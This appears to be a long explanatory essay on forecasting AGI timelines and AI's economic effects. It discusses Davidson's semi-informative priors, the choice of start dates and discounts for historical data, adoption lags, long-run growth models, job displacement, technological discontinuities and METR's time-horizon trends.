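A later start date excludes older trials, just as a shorter rolling window does. Excluding them could raise or lower the estimate from the flood record, but it can only raise Davidson's forecast, because every trial in that record is a failure.

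The count of trials could start in 2000 instead of 1956, since 2000 is roughly when a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to that of a human brain. Someone who thinks AGI had no real chance before then would see the earlier failures as uninformative. At the other extreme, the count could start in 5000 BC, because people have tried to automate their work since the first societies. The table shows forecasts for 2036 with calendar years as trials.

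| First-trial probability | 5000 BC, all years equal | 5000 BC, years weighted by technological progress | 1956 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 0.23% | 7.3% | 20% | 43% |
| 1/100 | 0.22% | 5.0% | 8.9% | 12% |
| 1/300 | 0.22% | 3.1% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.20% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Davidson concludes that the start date matters much less than the first-trial probability. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 discards 44 failures and raises the chance of AGI in the next year only from 1/364 to 1/320, because the prior already makes AGI unlikely and the failures lower the chance only a little. Under Laplace's rule, the low chance comes almost entirely from the failures, so the same change triples it, from 1/66 to 1/22.

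The start date matters more with the other trial definitions because there are more failures to discard. For researcher-years, starting in 2000 raises the central forecast from 8% to 10%. With a first-trial probability of 1/100 and research growing by 16% a year, starting in 2000 raises the forecast from 15% to 25%.

Counting every year since 5000 BC equally gives a forecast of about 0.2% for any first-trial probability in the table. But as Epoch AI notes, this implies that ancient people were as likely to build AGI in a given year as people are today. Davidson therefore weights each year by how much technology advanced in it, measured by growth in French income per person. The average year from 1956 to 2020 counts as one trial, and the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 together count as 139. Weighting by world population gives 168 trials and by economic growth 220, so all three measures lead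 to forecasts of about 3% when the first-trial probability is 1/300.

An early start date is equivalent to a more pessimistic prior. Starting in 5000 BC with a first-trial probability of 1/100 and 139 failed trials before 1956 gives the same forecasts as starting in 1956 with a first-trial probability of 1/239. Someone who is unsure whether the older failures count can therefore lower the first-trial probability instead of moving the start date.

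### Choosing a unit is choosing a discount

Counting trials still requires deciding how much the past should count. With growth of 11% a year, if a trial were one researcher-year instead of a 1% increase in the total, the years from 2021 to 2036 would contain more than four times as many trials as all the years before. Each past year would get 0.90 times the weight of the year after it (λ = 0.90). With 1% increases, every year of steady growth contains the same number of trials, which is equivalent to no discount. The same data on researchers can therefore give a half-life of 6.6 years or an infinite one, depending on how a trial is defined.

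Davidson rejects defining a trial as one researcher-year, partly because continued failure would not lower the estimated yearly chance of success. After a long run of failures, the chance per trial is about one divided by the number of failed trials. But if research grows by 11% a year, the number of trials next year is about 11% of the number that have already failed. The chance of success therefore stays near 10% a year, even after a thousand years without AGI.

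The argument for 1% increases comes from an economic model of research. In this model, the level of technology A grows according to

growth of A per year = δ × researchers × A^φ

where δ is a constant and φ measures how much existing technology helps or hinders further research. If φ is less than 1, as data on past research suggest, A is proportional to the total number of researcher-years raised to the power 1/(1 − φ). With φ = 0.5, for example, each 1% increase in researcher-years improves technology by about 2%. To get a constant chance per trial, Davidson has to add that every 1% improvement in technology is equally likely to produce AGI.

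That last assumption has much less support than the economic model. It represents uncertainty about how many orders of magnitude more effort AGI will take, but it doesn't follow from any data. It is also a large assumption to include in the definition of a trial, and Hanson (2020), in *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, remarks that readers have to dig deep when a mathematical paper scatters its key assumptions.

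For computing power, the assumption implies that going from $1.00 to $1.01 worth of computing in 1956 was as likely to produce AGI as a 1% increase on GPT-3. If AGI requires some minimum amount of computing power, the early increases had no chance of producing it, so their failure isn't evidence against later success and the count should start near the minimum. Starting at 10²¹ operations is one way to do this, but the minimum is a guess. The chance per trial can also change for other reasons, such as a new idea that makes all later experiments more productive. The forecaster then has the same drift problem as before, but in the rate per trial instead of the rate per year.

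### Is AGI a series of trials?

Inventing the electric light bulb was partly a matter of repeated trials. Thomas Edison's team tried thousands of plant materials for the filament, and any of them might have worked. But inventors in ancient Greece would have failed no matter how many materials they tried, because they had no source of electric current. The chance that a trial would succeed was zero for most of history and rose as the necessary knowledge and materials became available. Critics of Davidson's model can argue that AGI is similar, and that a constant chance per trial makes sense only over a short period.

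Davidson accepts that the assumption is unrealistic and gives several replies, one of which is to start counting later. For example, if AGI was impossible during the first ten years of research, the count can begin in 1966. This correction is rough because the chance would have risen gradually instead of jumping in that year.

Another reply is a model in which AGI requires several independent tasks, each with its own series of trials. The chance of finishing all of them is very low at first and rises for some decades. Davidson adjusts the inputs so that the chance of AGI within the first 100 years remains 25%. The forecast for 2036 is 4.2% with one task, 5.4% with two and 6.9% with 100. It rises because adding tasks moves probability from the earliest years of research to later ones. Requiring the tasks to be completed in a fixed order has a similar but stronger effect.

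These models make no assumption about how many tasks remained in 2020, which could have been just one. Knowing the number could change the forecast drastically. With Laplace's prior and 64 years of failure for each task, the chance of finishing by 2036 is 20% if one task remains, 4% if two do, and 0.8% if three do. These figures assume that progress on each task is independent of progress on the others, which is hardly realistic for AI, where a single method often improves many abilities at once. The main disagreement is over whether anyone can tell how many tasks are left. Davidson deliberately excludes such judgements, so the model suits a forecaster who has no view on the number.

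Davidson also argues that the model doesn't need trials. Its formulas amount to a probability distribution over the total effort that AGI will take, and a forecaster can judge that distribution directly. Davidson expects that other reasonable distributions with similar inputs would change the forecast by less than a factor of two, but acknowledges that the argument is not conclusive. A factor of two is smaller than the sixfold range that comes from the first-trial probability, but as large as the difference between counting years and counting researchers.

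### The 2021 forecasts in 2026

Davidson's forecasts for research and computing power can now be compared with what happened. In the $100 million case, the computing power used in the largest training run would double about 11 times between 2020 and 2036, and in the $100 billion case 21 times. At an even pace, that is four or eight doublings by the end of 2026. Meta trained Llama 3.1 in 2024 with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, already seven doublings more than GPT-3. Computing power therefore grew much faster than in the lower case, and at least about as fast as in the higher one.

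By Davidson's conversion, those seven doublings count as 23 ordinary years of trials, and as 23 more years of failure if they did not produce AGI. If the totals for 2036 stay the same, the chance of AGI in the remaining years would be less than 3% in the $100 million case and about 8% in the $100 billion case. Growth that comes sooner than expected lowers the forecast for later years, unless the forecaster also expects more growth by 2036 than before.

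Research effort is harder to compare, because measures of its growth vary widely. Davidson cites past growth rates ranging from 3% a year for all AI publications over about a decade to 21% a year for attendance at the largest conferences. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, these two rates give forecasts of 3.2% and 11%. At the central growth rate of 11% a year, total researcher-years would have grown by 87% between the end of 2020 and the end of 2026. A count of people would also leave out any research that AI systems do themselves.

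When each trial is a calendar year, a few more years without AGI barely change the estimated annual chance. If nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026, the chance for the next year falls only from 1/364 to 1/370. The forecast chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2% to 2.6%, almost entirely because ten years remain instead of 16.

This calculation would be the same if AI had made no progress since 2020, because the model uses only whether AGI exists, not how much more AI systems can do in 2026 than when Davidson wrote. Davidson intended the result as a starting point to be adjusted with other evidence, and advises that when progress toward a goal is measurable, it is often better to extrapolate the speed of that progress.

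## Does accelerating technology justify discounting history before computers?

Davidson's counts of failed attempts at AGI began as early as 5000 BC and as late as 2000. Other forecasts about AI involve the same choice. Someone who wants to know how quickly companies will adopt AI, or how many jobs it will displace, can look back to the steam engine or only to the personal computer. The usual reason for a late start is that technology changes much faster than it used to, which makes older cases a poor guide. As an argument for discounting, this needs four premises:

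1. Technological change has accelerated.
2. The acceleration changed the particular rate that the forecast is about.
3. Nobody can correct the old cases for the change.
4. Enough recent cases remain to estimate the rate without the old ones.

If the acceleration did not change the base rate, old cases are as informative as new ones. If forecasters can correct the old cases, as engineers did for the river with paved land upstream, discarding them wastes evidence. If few recent cases remain, discarding the old ones can add more sampling error than the drift error it removes. The premises for discounting may hold for some questions but not others, so it is best to check them separately for adoption, economic growth, jobs and sudden jumps in progress.

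### How long technologies take to arrive

The best evidence of acceleration comes from adoption lags, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. The lag averaged 45 years and was shorter for newer technologies. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this work to 31 technologies. They inferred each arrival date from the shape of a country's usage curve, which climbs steeply at first and then flattens. The average lag was 117 years for mechanical spindles, 49 for electricity, 14 for personal computers, six for the internet and two for 4G mobile networks.

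A line fitted to all the technologies shows the lag shrinking by 1.1% for each later year of invention, so it halves about every 62 years. For a technology invented in 2022, the line gives a typical lag of about eight years. Weighting all the cases equally gives an average of 41 years, which is far too long if the trend has continued. But estimating the slope of the line still requires the old cases, as it does with a steadily rising flood rate.

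Fink and colleagues also fit a separate line to technologies invented after 1990, in which the lag halves every 12 years and would be less than two years for a technology invented in 2022. This is weak evidence of a break because the sample contains only 2G, 3G and 4G, each an upgrade of the one before. The lags for these networks are measured from their commercial launch, whereas the lag for solar power is measured from the first silicon cell in 1954 and the lag for electric cars from a General Motors prototype in 1973. The 4G data also end 14 years after launch, so they could not show a longer lag.

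The kind of technology can matter more than when it was invented. The average lag for solar power was 56 years, about three times what the full trend line predicts, while the lag for 4G was about a fifth of its predicted length. In advanced economies, the year of invention accounts for only 20% of the variation in the logarithm of the lag.

A technology's arrival in a country is also different from its widespread use. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that adoption lags in rich and poor countries converged over the last two centuries, while their eventual levels of use diverged. Older cases can therefore need a different discount when forecasting the time to first use than when forecasting the depth of use.

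### Surveys of generative AI

Generative AI has spread quickly by historical standards. In a poll for Verasight's *Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones* (2026), 64% of American adults said they had used AI tools in the past month. Verasight estimates that Americans have adopted AI about twice as fast as television in the 1950s and four times as fast as mobile phones in the 1990s. Bick, Blandin and colleagues found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) that 62% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI by May 2026, and that 45% of workers used it for their jobs.

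Estimates of AI use at work depend on the question asked. Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that 38% of employed adults used chatbots for work tasks. The Next Web (2026) cites another Pew finding that 21% of workers use AI in their jobs.

Bick and colleagues describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". More than 20% of workers use generative AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70% do in only about one in six. Among people who use it for work, average weekly hours of use have been flat since November 2024. Earlier users may still be using it more over time, because new users keep joining and would hold the average down if they begin with light use.

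The base rate for time to first use has therefore changed, and there are plenty of recent data on it. The surveys are much less informative about how long companies will take to reorganise around AI, because they have hardly begun to do so.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that older technologies remain a good guide to AI's economic effects. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which transformed the economy. They distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of products and the diffusion of those products through the economy. They argue that diffusion takes decades because people have to learn new skills, companies have to reorganise and laws have to change, and that better models do little to speed this up.

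Opponents of discounting use electricity as one of their main examples. Factory owners at first replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor, and gained little. Productivity rose only when they gave machines their own motors and rearranged factories around the flow of work, nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. If the delay came from reorganising work, and reorganising work is no faster today, the age of this case is no reason to discount it.

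Several findings from 2026 fit this view. Bick and colleagues compared actual AI use with "exposure scores", which predict how much AI could affect an occupation. Depending on the score used, these explained 5% to 53% of the variation in use across occupations. Clerical and administrative workers used generative AI less than the scores predicted, and Bick and colleagues suggest that privacy rules, compliance rules and modest technical skills may hold them back. According to The Next Web, 51% of US adults do not use chatbots, and most of them say this is because they lack interest, rather than access or ability.

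Critics can reply that part of the old delay no longer applies. Electricity required power stations and wiring, whereas a chatbot runs on phones and computers people already own. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves cite cost when they warn against comparing AI's early uptake with that of the personal computer. They also note that although about 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, their use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. The share of adults using it has grown a great deal since then, but the time each user spends with it at work has not.

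There are signs that use will deepen. Bick and colleagues found that experienced users apply generative AI to more tasks, and that workers with some tasks well suited to it are more likely to use it for their other tasks too. One would expect this if learning the technology takes effort once and each new use then takes little. The shallow phase could then be much shorter than it was for electricity, but a survey that began in 2024 cannot show by how much.

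Another reply is that delays in the whole economy need not apply to the people who develop AI. In the same survey, 87% of computer and information research scientists used generative AI at work, the highest share of any occupation, compared with 8% of receptionists. Factories in the 1890s are a poor reference class for forecasting how AI will affect AI research because of who worked in them, regardless of how old the example is. The historical record also contains no technology that could do an entire office job without a trained user. Such a system would remove much of the need for learning, but not the need to settle who is liable for its mistakes.

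The adoption of electricity is therefore weak evidence about when people will first use AI, but stronger evidence about how long organisations will take to rebuild their work around it.

### More researchers, but no faster growth

Even a large acceleration in one part of the economy may leave the overall growth rate unchanged. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divide growth into two parts:

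economic growth = research productivity × number of researchers

Between the 1930s and the early 21st century, the effective number of US researchers rose by a factor of 23, while research productivity fell by a factor of 41, so growth from new ideas fell by a factor of about 1.8. The density of transistors on computer chips kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity also fell in agriculture, medicine and more than 85% of the firms that Bloom and colleagues examined.

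Someone who multiplied today's number of researchers by the research productivity of the 1930s would overestimate growth 41-fold, because each researcher now adds less to growth. The argument about acceleration suggests the opposite error, that relying on old cases would make forecasts too low. Research productivity has fallen by about 5% a year on average, halving every 14 years, so a forecaster can correct for the decline with a trend.

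Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute the explanation that ideas have become harder to find. They find that patents per unit of research spending have increased, while firms' average growth, after accounting for patents, has declined. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas. The distinction matters for AI because, as Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out, if ideas have become harder to find, adding huge numbers of AI researchers is what is needed. If the obstacle is turning ideas into growth, they may help much less. Under either explanation, decades of rising research effort did not make the US economy grow faster.

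### The long record of economic growth

Over thousands of years, by contrast, economic growth has sped up enormously. The earliest doublings of world output may have taken millennia, while the one between 2000 and 2019 took 19 years. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fits this history with a model in which growth depends on the size of the economy. Leaving out random shocks and depreciation, the model is

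growth rate = s × (world output)^B

If B is 0, the economy grows at a constant rate. If B is above 0, growth speeds up as the economy expands, and output becomes infinite at a finite date. The time left until then is

1 / (B × current growth rate)

With data from 10,000 BCE onward, Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%. The model's median date for infinite output is 2047. Since infinite output is impossible, Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. Output might increase greatly, most plausibly because of AI, or it might collapse.

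The 2047 date depends on old data outweighing recent data. Output grew by about 3.6% a year between 2000 and 2019. At that rate, with B at 0.55, the formula puts the date about 50 years after 2019, not 28. A date of 2047 would require the economy to have been growing by more than 6% a year in 2019.

Forecasters who drop the early record are therefore more likely to predict steady growth. Open Philanthropy explains in a summary of Roodman's work that growth before 1800 was very slow and came mostly from population growth. A forecaster who starts in 1820 still sees some acceleration in world output because industrialisation was spreading, but one who starts in 1950 sees none because world output grew faster in the 1950s and 1960s than it has since.

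An older model, Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), divides history into phases of steady growth. As Roodman summarises it, Hanson extrapolates from the hunting, farming and industrial phases to a further one in which output would double within days. The extrapolation relies on very few transitions, all of which happened before the computer age.

The base rate of accelerations in economic growth also depends heavily on whether time is measured in years or in doublings of world output. Roodman's data put world output at about $1.3 billion in 25,000 BCE and $73.6 trillion in 2019, which is roughly 16 doublings. There were two big accelerations in that time, from farming and from industry. If every year counts equally, they imply a chance of about 0.15% for any 20-year period. If every doubling counts equally, the chance is one in eight per doubling,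 and the latest doubling took only 19 years. Two cases are too few to show which unit is right, but both predate computers, so an estimate that ignored earlier history would have no cases to count.

#### Are the early data good enough?

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, objects that the early figures are too unreliable to show a long acceleration in growth. For example, in an influential 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, the estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC appear to come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Growth rose around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel concludes that a single transition fits the evidence at least as well as an acceleration that began with the invention of farming.

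Fairly small errors in population estimates can turn an apparent acceleration in growth into a slowdown. By commonly used estimates, world population rose from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 170 million in 1 CE and 425 million in 1500. This implies growth of 0.037% a year in the first period and 0.061% in the second. If the population in 1 CE was 1.5 times as large, the rates become 0.042% and 0.034%, which means growth slowed.

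In a reply under Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepts that the data for 1 to 1500 CE are very noisy, but argues that the better data since 1500 still show continuous acceleration. He adds that a model with several separate growth phases has more parameters to adjust, so any particular version of it starts out less probable. Roodman, replying to *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, points out that Garfinkel mostly tests whether the growth rate was proportional to output (B = 1), whereas any B above 0 produces acceleration. But he also finds it plausible that growth accelerated in episodes that are all in the past.

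Unreliable data call for a discount, but one based on the size of the likely errors. Roodman gives each figure a weight of

1 / (1 + 2h²)

where h is its margin of error as a proportion. The margin is 25% for 1700, 75% for 1 CE and 100% for 10,000 BCE, so the weights are 89%, 47% and 33%. If the earliest figures are little more than guesses, even a third is too much. Reducing their weight further should make a forecaster less certain about future growth in general. It does not provide evidence that growth will stay at its recent rate.

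A long record can also mislead when the mechanism behind it changes. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted an accelerating curve to 2,000 years of world population, and the curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. But by 2020, population was growing by only about 1% a year. Birth rates had fallen as countries became richer, and a few decades of recent data showed this far better than the previous two millennia of data.

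### Jobs lost and created

The long record is reassuring about jobs. Farming's share of US employment fell from about 40% in 1900 to about 2% in 2000, and most people found other work. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo examine whether this pattern has weakened. They divide technology's effect on the demand for labour into displacement, which occurs when machines take over tasks from people, and reinstatement, which occurs when new tasks for people appear. They infer both from changes in labour's share of income within US industries.

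| Period | Displacement | Reinstatement | Net effect on labour demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1987 | −0.48% a year | +0.47% a year | −0.01% a year |
| 1987–2017 | −0.70% a year | +0.35% a year | −0.35% a year |

Over ten years, the earlier rates imply a net loss of 0.1% and the later ones a loss of 3.5%, so dropping the older data makes the projection for workers worse. These figures are not forecasts of unemployment, because they leave out the extra demand for labour that comes from higher productivity.

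The change is large, but 30 years in one country provide less evidence than 30 separate cases would, because the same few technologies and policies influenced most of those years. The slowdown in reinstatement might also be temporary. New kinds of work can appear long after a technology displaces old ones, and a record that begins in 1987 would miss some of these delayed effects.

The record for generative AI is short and hard to interpret. The Next Web reports that Meta and Microsoft cut 23,000 jobs on a single day in April 2026 and gave AI investment as the reason. But a company may cut jobs to pay for AI before AI has taken over any tasks, and a count of layoffs leaves out the jobs that other employers create.

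### Sudden jumps in progress

Some forecasts depend on whether AI will improve smoothly or in jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated in 2020, looks for jumps in 38 technological trends. It measures each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a record had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, which is a discontinuity of 95 years.

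*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes ten events that caused clear jumps of more than 100 years of progress, from an Egyptian pyramid built around 2650 BC to a ceramic superconductor discovered in 1987. Seven happened between 1800 and 1949, including the first transatlantic telegraph, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and the first nuclear weapons. Only two have happened since 1950, so the rate fell from one every 21 years to one every 35 years. If the rate had been constant since 1800, there would still be about a 40% chance of so few events since 1950. The decline may therefore be luck, but there is no sign of an increase.

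Jumps before 1800 are scarce, but Grace notes that this may be because there are fewer data. The rate of large, clear jumps is about 0.1% a year when averaged across trends, but only about 0.02% a year when the years of all the trends are pooled. AI Impacts warns that the pooled figure depends heavily on how many thousands of poorly recorded years one counts.

Measuring jumps in years of progress also hides some of the acceleration. A century of progress is a sevenfold improvement for a technology that improves by 2% a year, but an improvement of about 400 trillion times for one that improves by 40% a year. Technologies that are already improving quickly can therefore hardly ever make a century-sized jump. A forecaster who cares about sudden tenfold improvements should count those directly, in both old and new trends.

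Whether something counts as a jump also depends on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. AI Impacts found 17 jumps of 10 to 100 years in the tonnage and weight of British warships between 1637 and 1876 when it extrapolated growth in straight lines or exponentials. When it used a curve that speeds up over time, it found none of more than ten years.

All these rates are probably too high for an ordinary technology, since people suggested many of the cases because they had looked sudden. About a third of the 38 trends had at least one large, clear jump. *A prior for technological discontinuities* starts from a broader list of 50 technologies, estimates that only four would meet the same standard, and says even that may be too many. The two AI trends in the original collection, chess ratings and image recognition, had no jump of even ten years.

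### Choosing the boundary

"Before computers" could mean before the first electronic computers in the 1940s, the personal computer in the 1970s or the World Wide Web around 1990. The next table shows how the average adoption lag in Fink and colleagues' data depends on the starting year, weighting each technology equally.

| Technologies invented | Number | Average adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Since 1779 | 31 | 41 years |
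| Since 1950 | 13 | 17 years |
| Since 1970 | 8 | 14 years |
| Since 1990 | 3 | 6 years |

Any of the last three rows could reasonably count as "the computer age", but their averages differ by a factor of three. Researchers also split the past at different dates. Fink and colleagues split their data at 1990, and Acemoglu and Restrepo at 1987. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, use 1925 and find that differences between countries have narrowed three times as fast for technologies developed since then. That acceleration may have begun before computers existed.

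With so many possible cutoff dates, a forecaster can easily pick one that supports a conclusion they have already reached. They can also drop old history for one question and keep it for another, because dropping it affects the two forecasts differently.

| Forecast | With older data | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Average adoption lag | 41 years (since 1779) | 17 years (since 1950) |
| World economic growth | Accelerating, perhaps explosively | Roughly steady |
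| Net effect of technology on US labour demand | −0.16% a year (1947–2017) | −0.35% a year (1987–2017) |
| Large, clear jumps in the trends studied | One every 24 years (since 1800) | One every 35 years (since 1950) |

Someone who expects AI to transform the world soon will be tempted to drop the old data on adoption and keep the old data on growth. A sceptic will be tempted to do the reverse, citing the slow adoption of electricity but only the last 70 years of growth. Either choice may be right, but whoever makes it needs a reason other than the forecast it produces.

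The remedy is to state what changed and leave out the same early period for every rate that the change affects. Suppose the reason is that software now reaches people through devices they already own. This justifies leaving out early data when estimating the arrival of chatbots, rival products or software that defends against misuse. It does not justify doing so for solar panels, electric cars or the growth of the whole economy.

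Now suppose the reason for discounting history before computers is that AI systems will do much of the world's research. This would affect growth, jumps in progress and perhaps jobs. But AI systems did hardly any research before the 2020s, so a forecaster who accepts this reason should regard data from 1990 as nearly as outdated as data from 1890, rather than draw the boundary at the invention of computers.

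Roodman handles the problem well by reporting results both with and without the oldest figures. One reason to leave them out is that the model may not suit the time before modern language, which Roodman dates to 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, because people could share ideas far less easily then. Dropping everything before 10,000 BCE moves the median date for infinite output from 2041 to 2047. Using yearly instead of ten-yearly data after 1950 is a much less conspicuous choice, but it moves the date further, from 2041 to 2060 in the full record.

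### How much history to use for each question

Discounting older cases is justified when forecasting adoption, but the discount should depend on the stage of adoption. Forecasts of when people will first use an AI product should rely on software, online services and current surveys. Solar panels and electric cars are better guides than 4G for physical products such as robots. Forecasts of when companies will have reorganised around AI should keep electricity and other old cases at close to full weight, with some allowance for the wiring and equipment that electricity needed and AI does not.

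For economic growth, age alone is a bad reason to discount data. The forecaster should give early figures less weight the larger their likely errors, and give substantial weight to both a steady-growth model and one that allows acceleration. Recent decades deserve the most weight in forecasts for the next few years, because growth has been fairly stable. They are much less informative about whether growth could accelerate again, since they contain no example of that happening.

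For jobs, the period since 1987 deserves more weight than the decades before it, but those decades should still count. The averages for 1947–2017 and 1987–2017 imply that technology will reduce labour demand on net by between 1.6% and 3.5% over ten years, before counting any gains from higher productivity. Neither average includes generative AI, so the uncertainty is wider than this range.

The case for discounting is weakest for sudden jumps. Their rate shows no increase since 1800, and only two of the large, clear jumps happened after 1950, too few to estimate a rate. It is better to keep the older cases, correct for how people selected them, and measure jumps as multiples of the previous level when the technology is improving fast.

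## How far back to fit trends in AI capabilities

Forecasters also have to choose how far back to look within the last few years of AI development, though here the rate of progress drifts rather than the frequency of an event. They usually draw a straight line through the scores of successive AI models and extend it. If progress sped up in 2024, a line fitted to all scores since 2019 is too shallow. A line fitted only to the latest models avoids that problem but rests on few data points, so chance can make it much too steep or too shallow.

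### METR's time horizons

The best-known series comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Length means how long the task takes a skilled human, not how long the model runs. METR had people and models attempt 170 software and research tasks, lasting from one second to about 30 hours. For each model, it fitted a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%.

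Across 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported a doubling time of 3.6 months and a horizon of up to 27 hours for public models. Starting from 27 hours, the horizon would reach 89 hours after a year if it doubled every seven months, and 272 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months.

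Kwa and colleagues had already noticed in March 2025 that the line through the 2024–2025 models was steeper, but they had much less confidence in it because it was based on only six models. If each model's horizon typically misses the trend by half a doubling, or a factor of 1.4, the standard error of the slope is 0.07 doublings a year with 13 models spread evenly over six years, and 0.48 with six models over 15 months. With the smaller sample, if the measured doubling time were 3.6 months, the true one could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.8 to 5 months.

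METR's January 2026 update shows how much the start date matters. METR (2026) fitted lines from three starting years, using both the original tasks and a revised set of 228. The last column starts from a 27-hour horizon and projects one year ahead using each fit to the revised tasks.

| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Horizon after one year |
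|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 98 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 186 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | about 460 hours |

METR rounds the full-record figure of 196 days to seven months. It re-estimated only 14 models on the revised tasks and used the old estimates for the three released before 2023. The results did not change much with more models. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* reports that METR's fits to data on 26 models up to April 2026 gave 188 days for the full record and 129 days since 2023.

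So far the newer trend has been more accurate. The longest horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, doubling every four months. Extrapolating the seven-month trend would have given only six hours.

### When the tasks change

Part of the apparent acceleration comes from a change in how METR measures capabilities. When METR revised its tasks, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although the history being measured was the same. The revision lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

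Each doubling of the time a task takes humans may also not add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between about two and 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in 2023, and by early 2025 the best models were near an hour. A fit that starts in 2023 therefore includes this easy stretch, and would show fast growth even if the models' underlying ability rose at a constant pace. This can't fully explain the fast growth, because horizons kept doubling quickly long after they had passed 30 minutes.

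Long horizons are also hard to measure. Of the 31 tasks in the revised set that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, and some more open-ended ones that test judgement. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

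Errors in the level of the horizon matter less than errors in its growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 shifts the forecast date for any given horizon by about four months. Using the wrong doubling time can shift it by years. Kwa and colleagues calculated that a model with a 39-minute horizon was 4.8 years from one-month tasks on the old trend, and that doubling the doubling time would add another 4.8 years.

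### Epoch's test for a break

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. One measure is its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The others are METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

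Epoch compared the curves by fitting each one to the data available at successive past dates and checking its predictions against later data. One can choose a discount factor the same way. The first fits used as few as four or five points. Epoch scored the curves mainly on their error over the six months after each date.

Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of the four measures. Two separate straight lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine the current rate of improvement precisely. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though it had only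 about a year of data from before reasoning models.

This result supports a cut-off based on the kind of model and not simply on its date, so an ordinary model released in 2025 belongs with the older ones. Fitting a single line through both groups can also overstate the trend. Suppose a capability grows by two doublings a year and also makes a one-off jump of one doubling in the middle of a two-year window. A straight line fitted to that window has a slope of 2.75 doublings a year, so the forecast will be too high even though the underlying growth rate hasn't changed.

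### A sharper break in pretraining loss

Pretraining is the first stage in building a language model, when it learns to predict text. A model's pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI published the losses of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two connected straight lines to these data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast.

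At those rates, capabilities improved more in the nine months after the break than in the three years before it. But the steep line covers only those nine months and a minority of the 13 models, and the fitting procedure chose the date of the break from the data. As with the flood record, choosing the date that way makes the difference between the two periods look more certain than it is.

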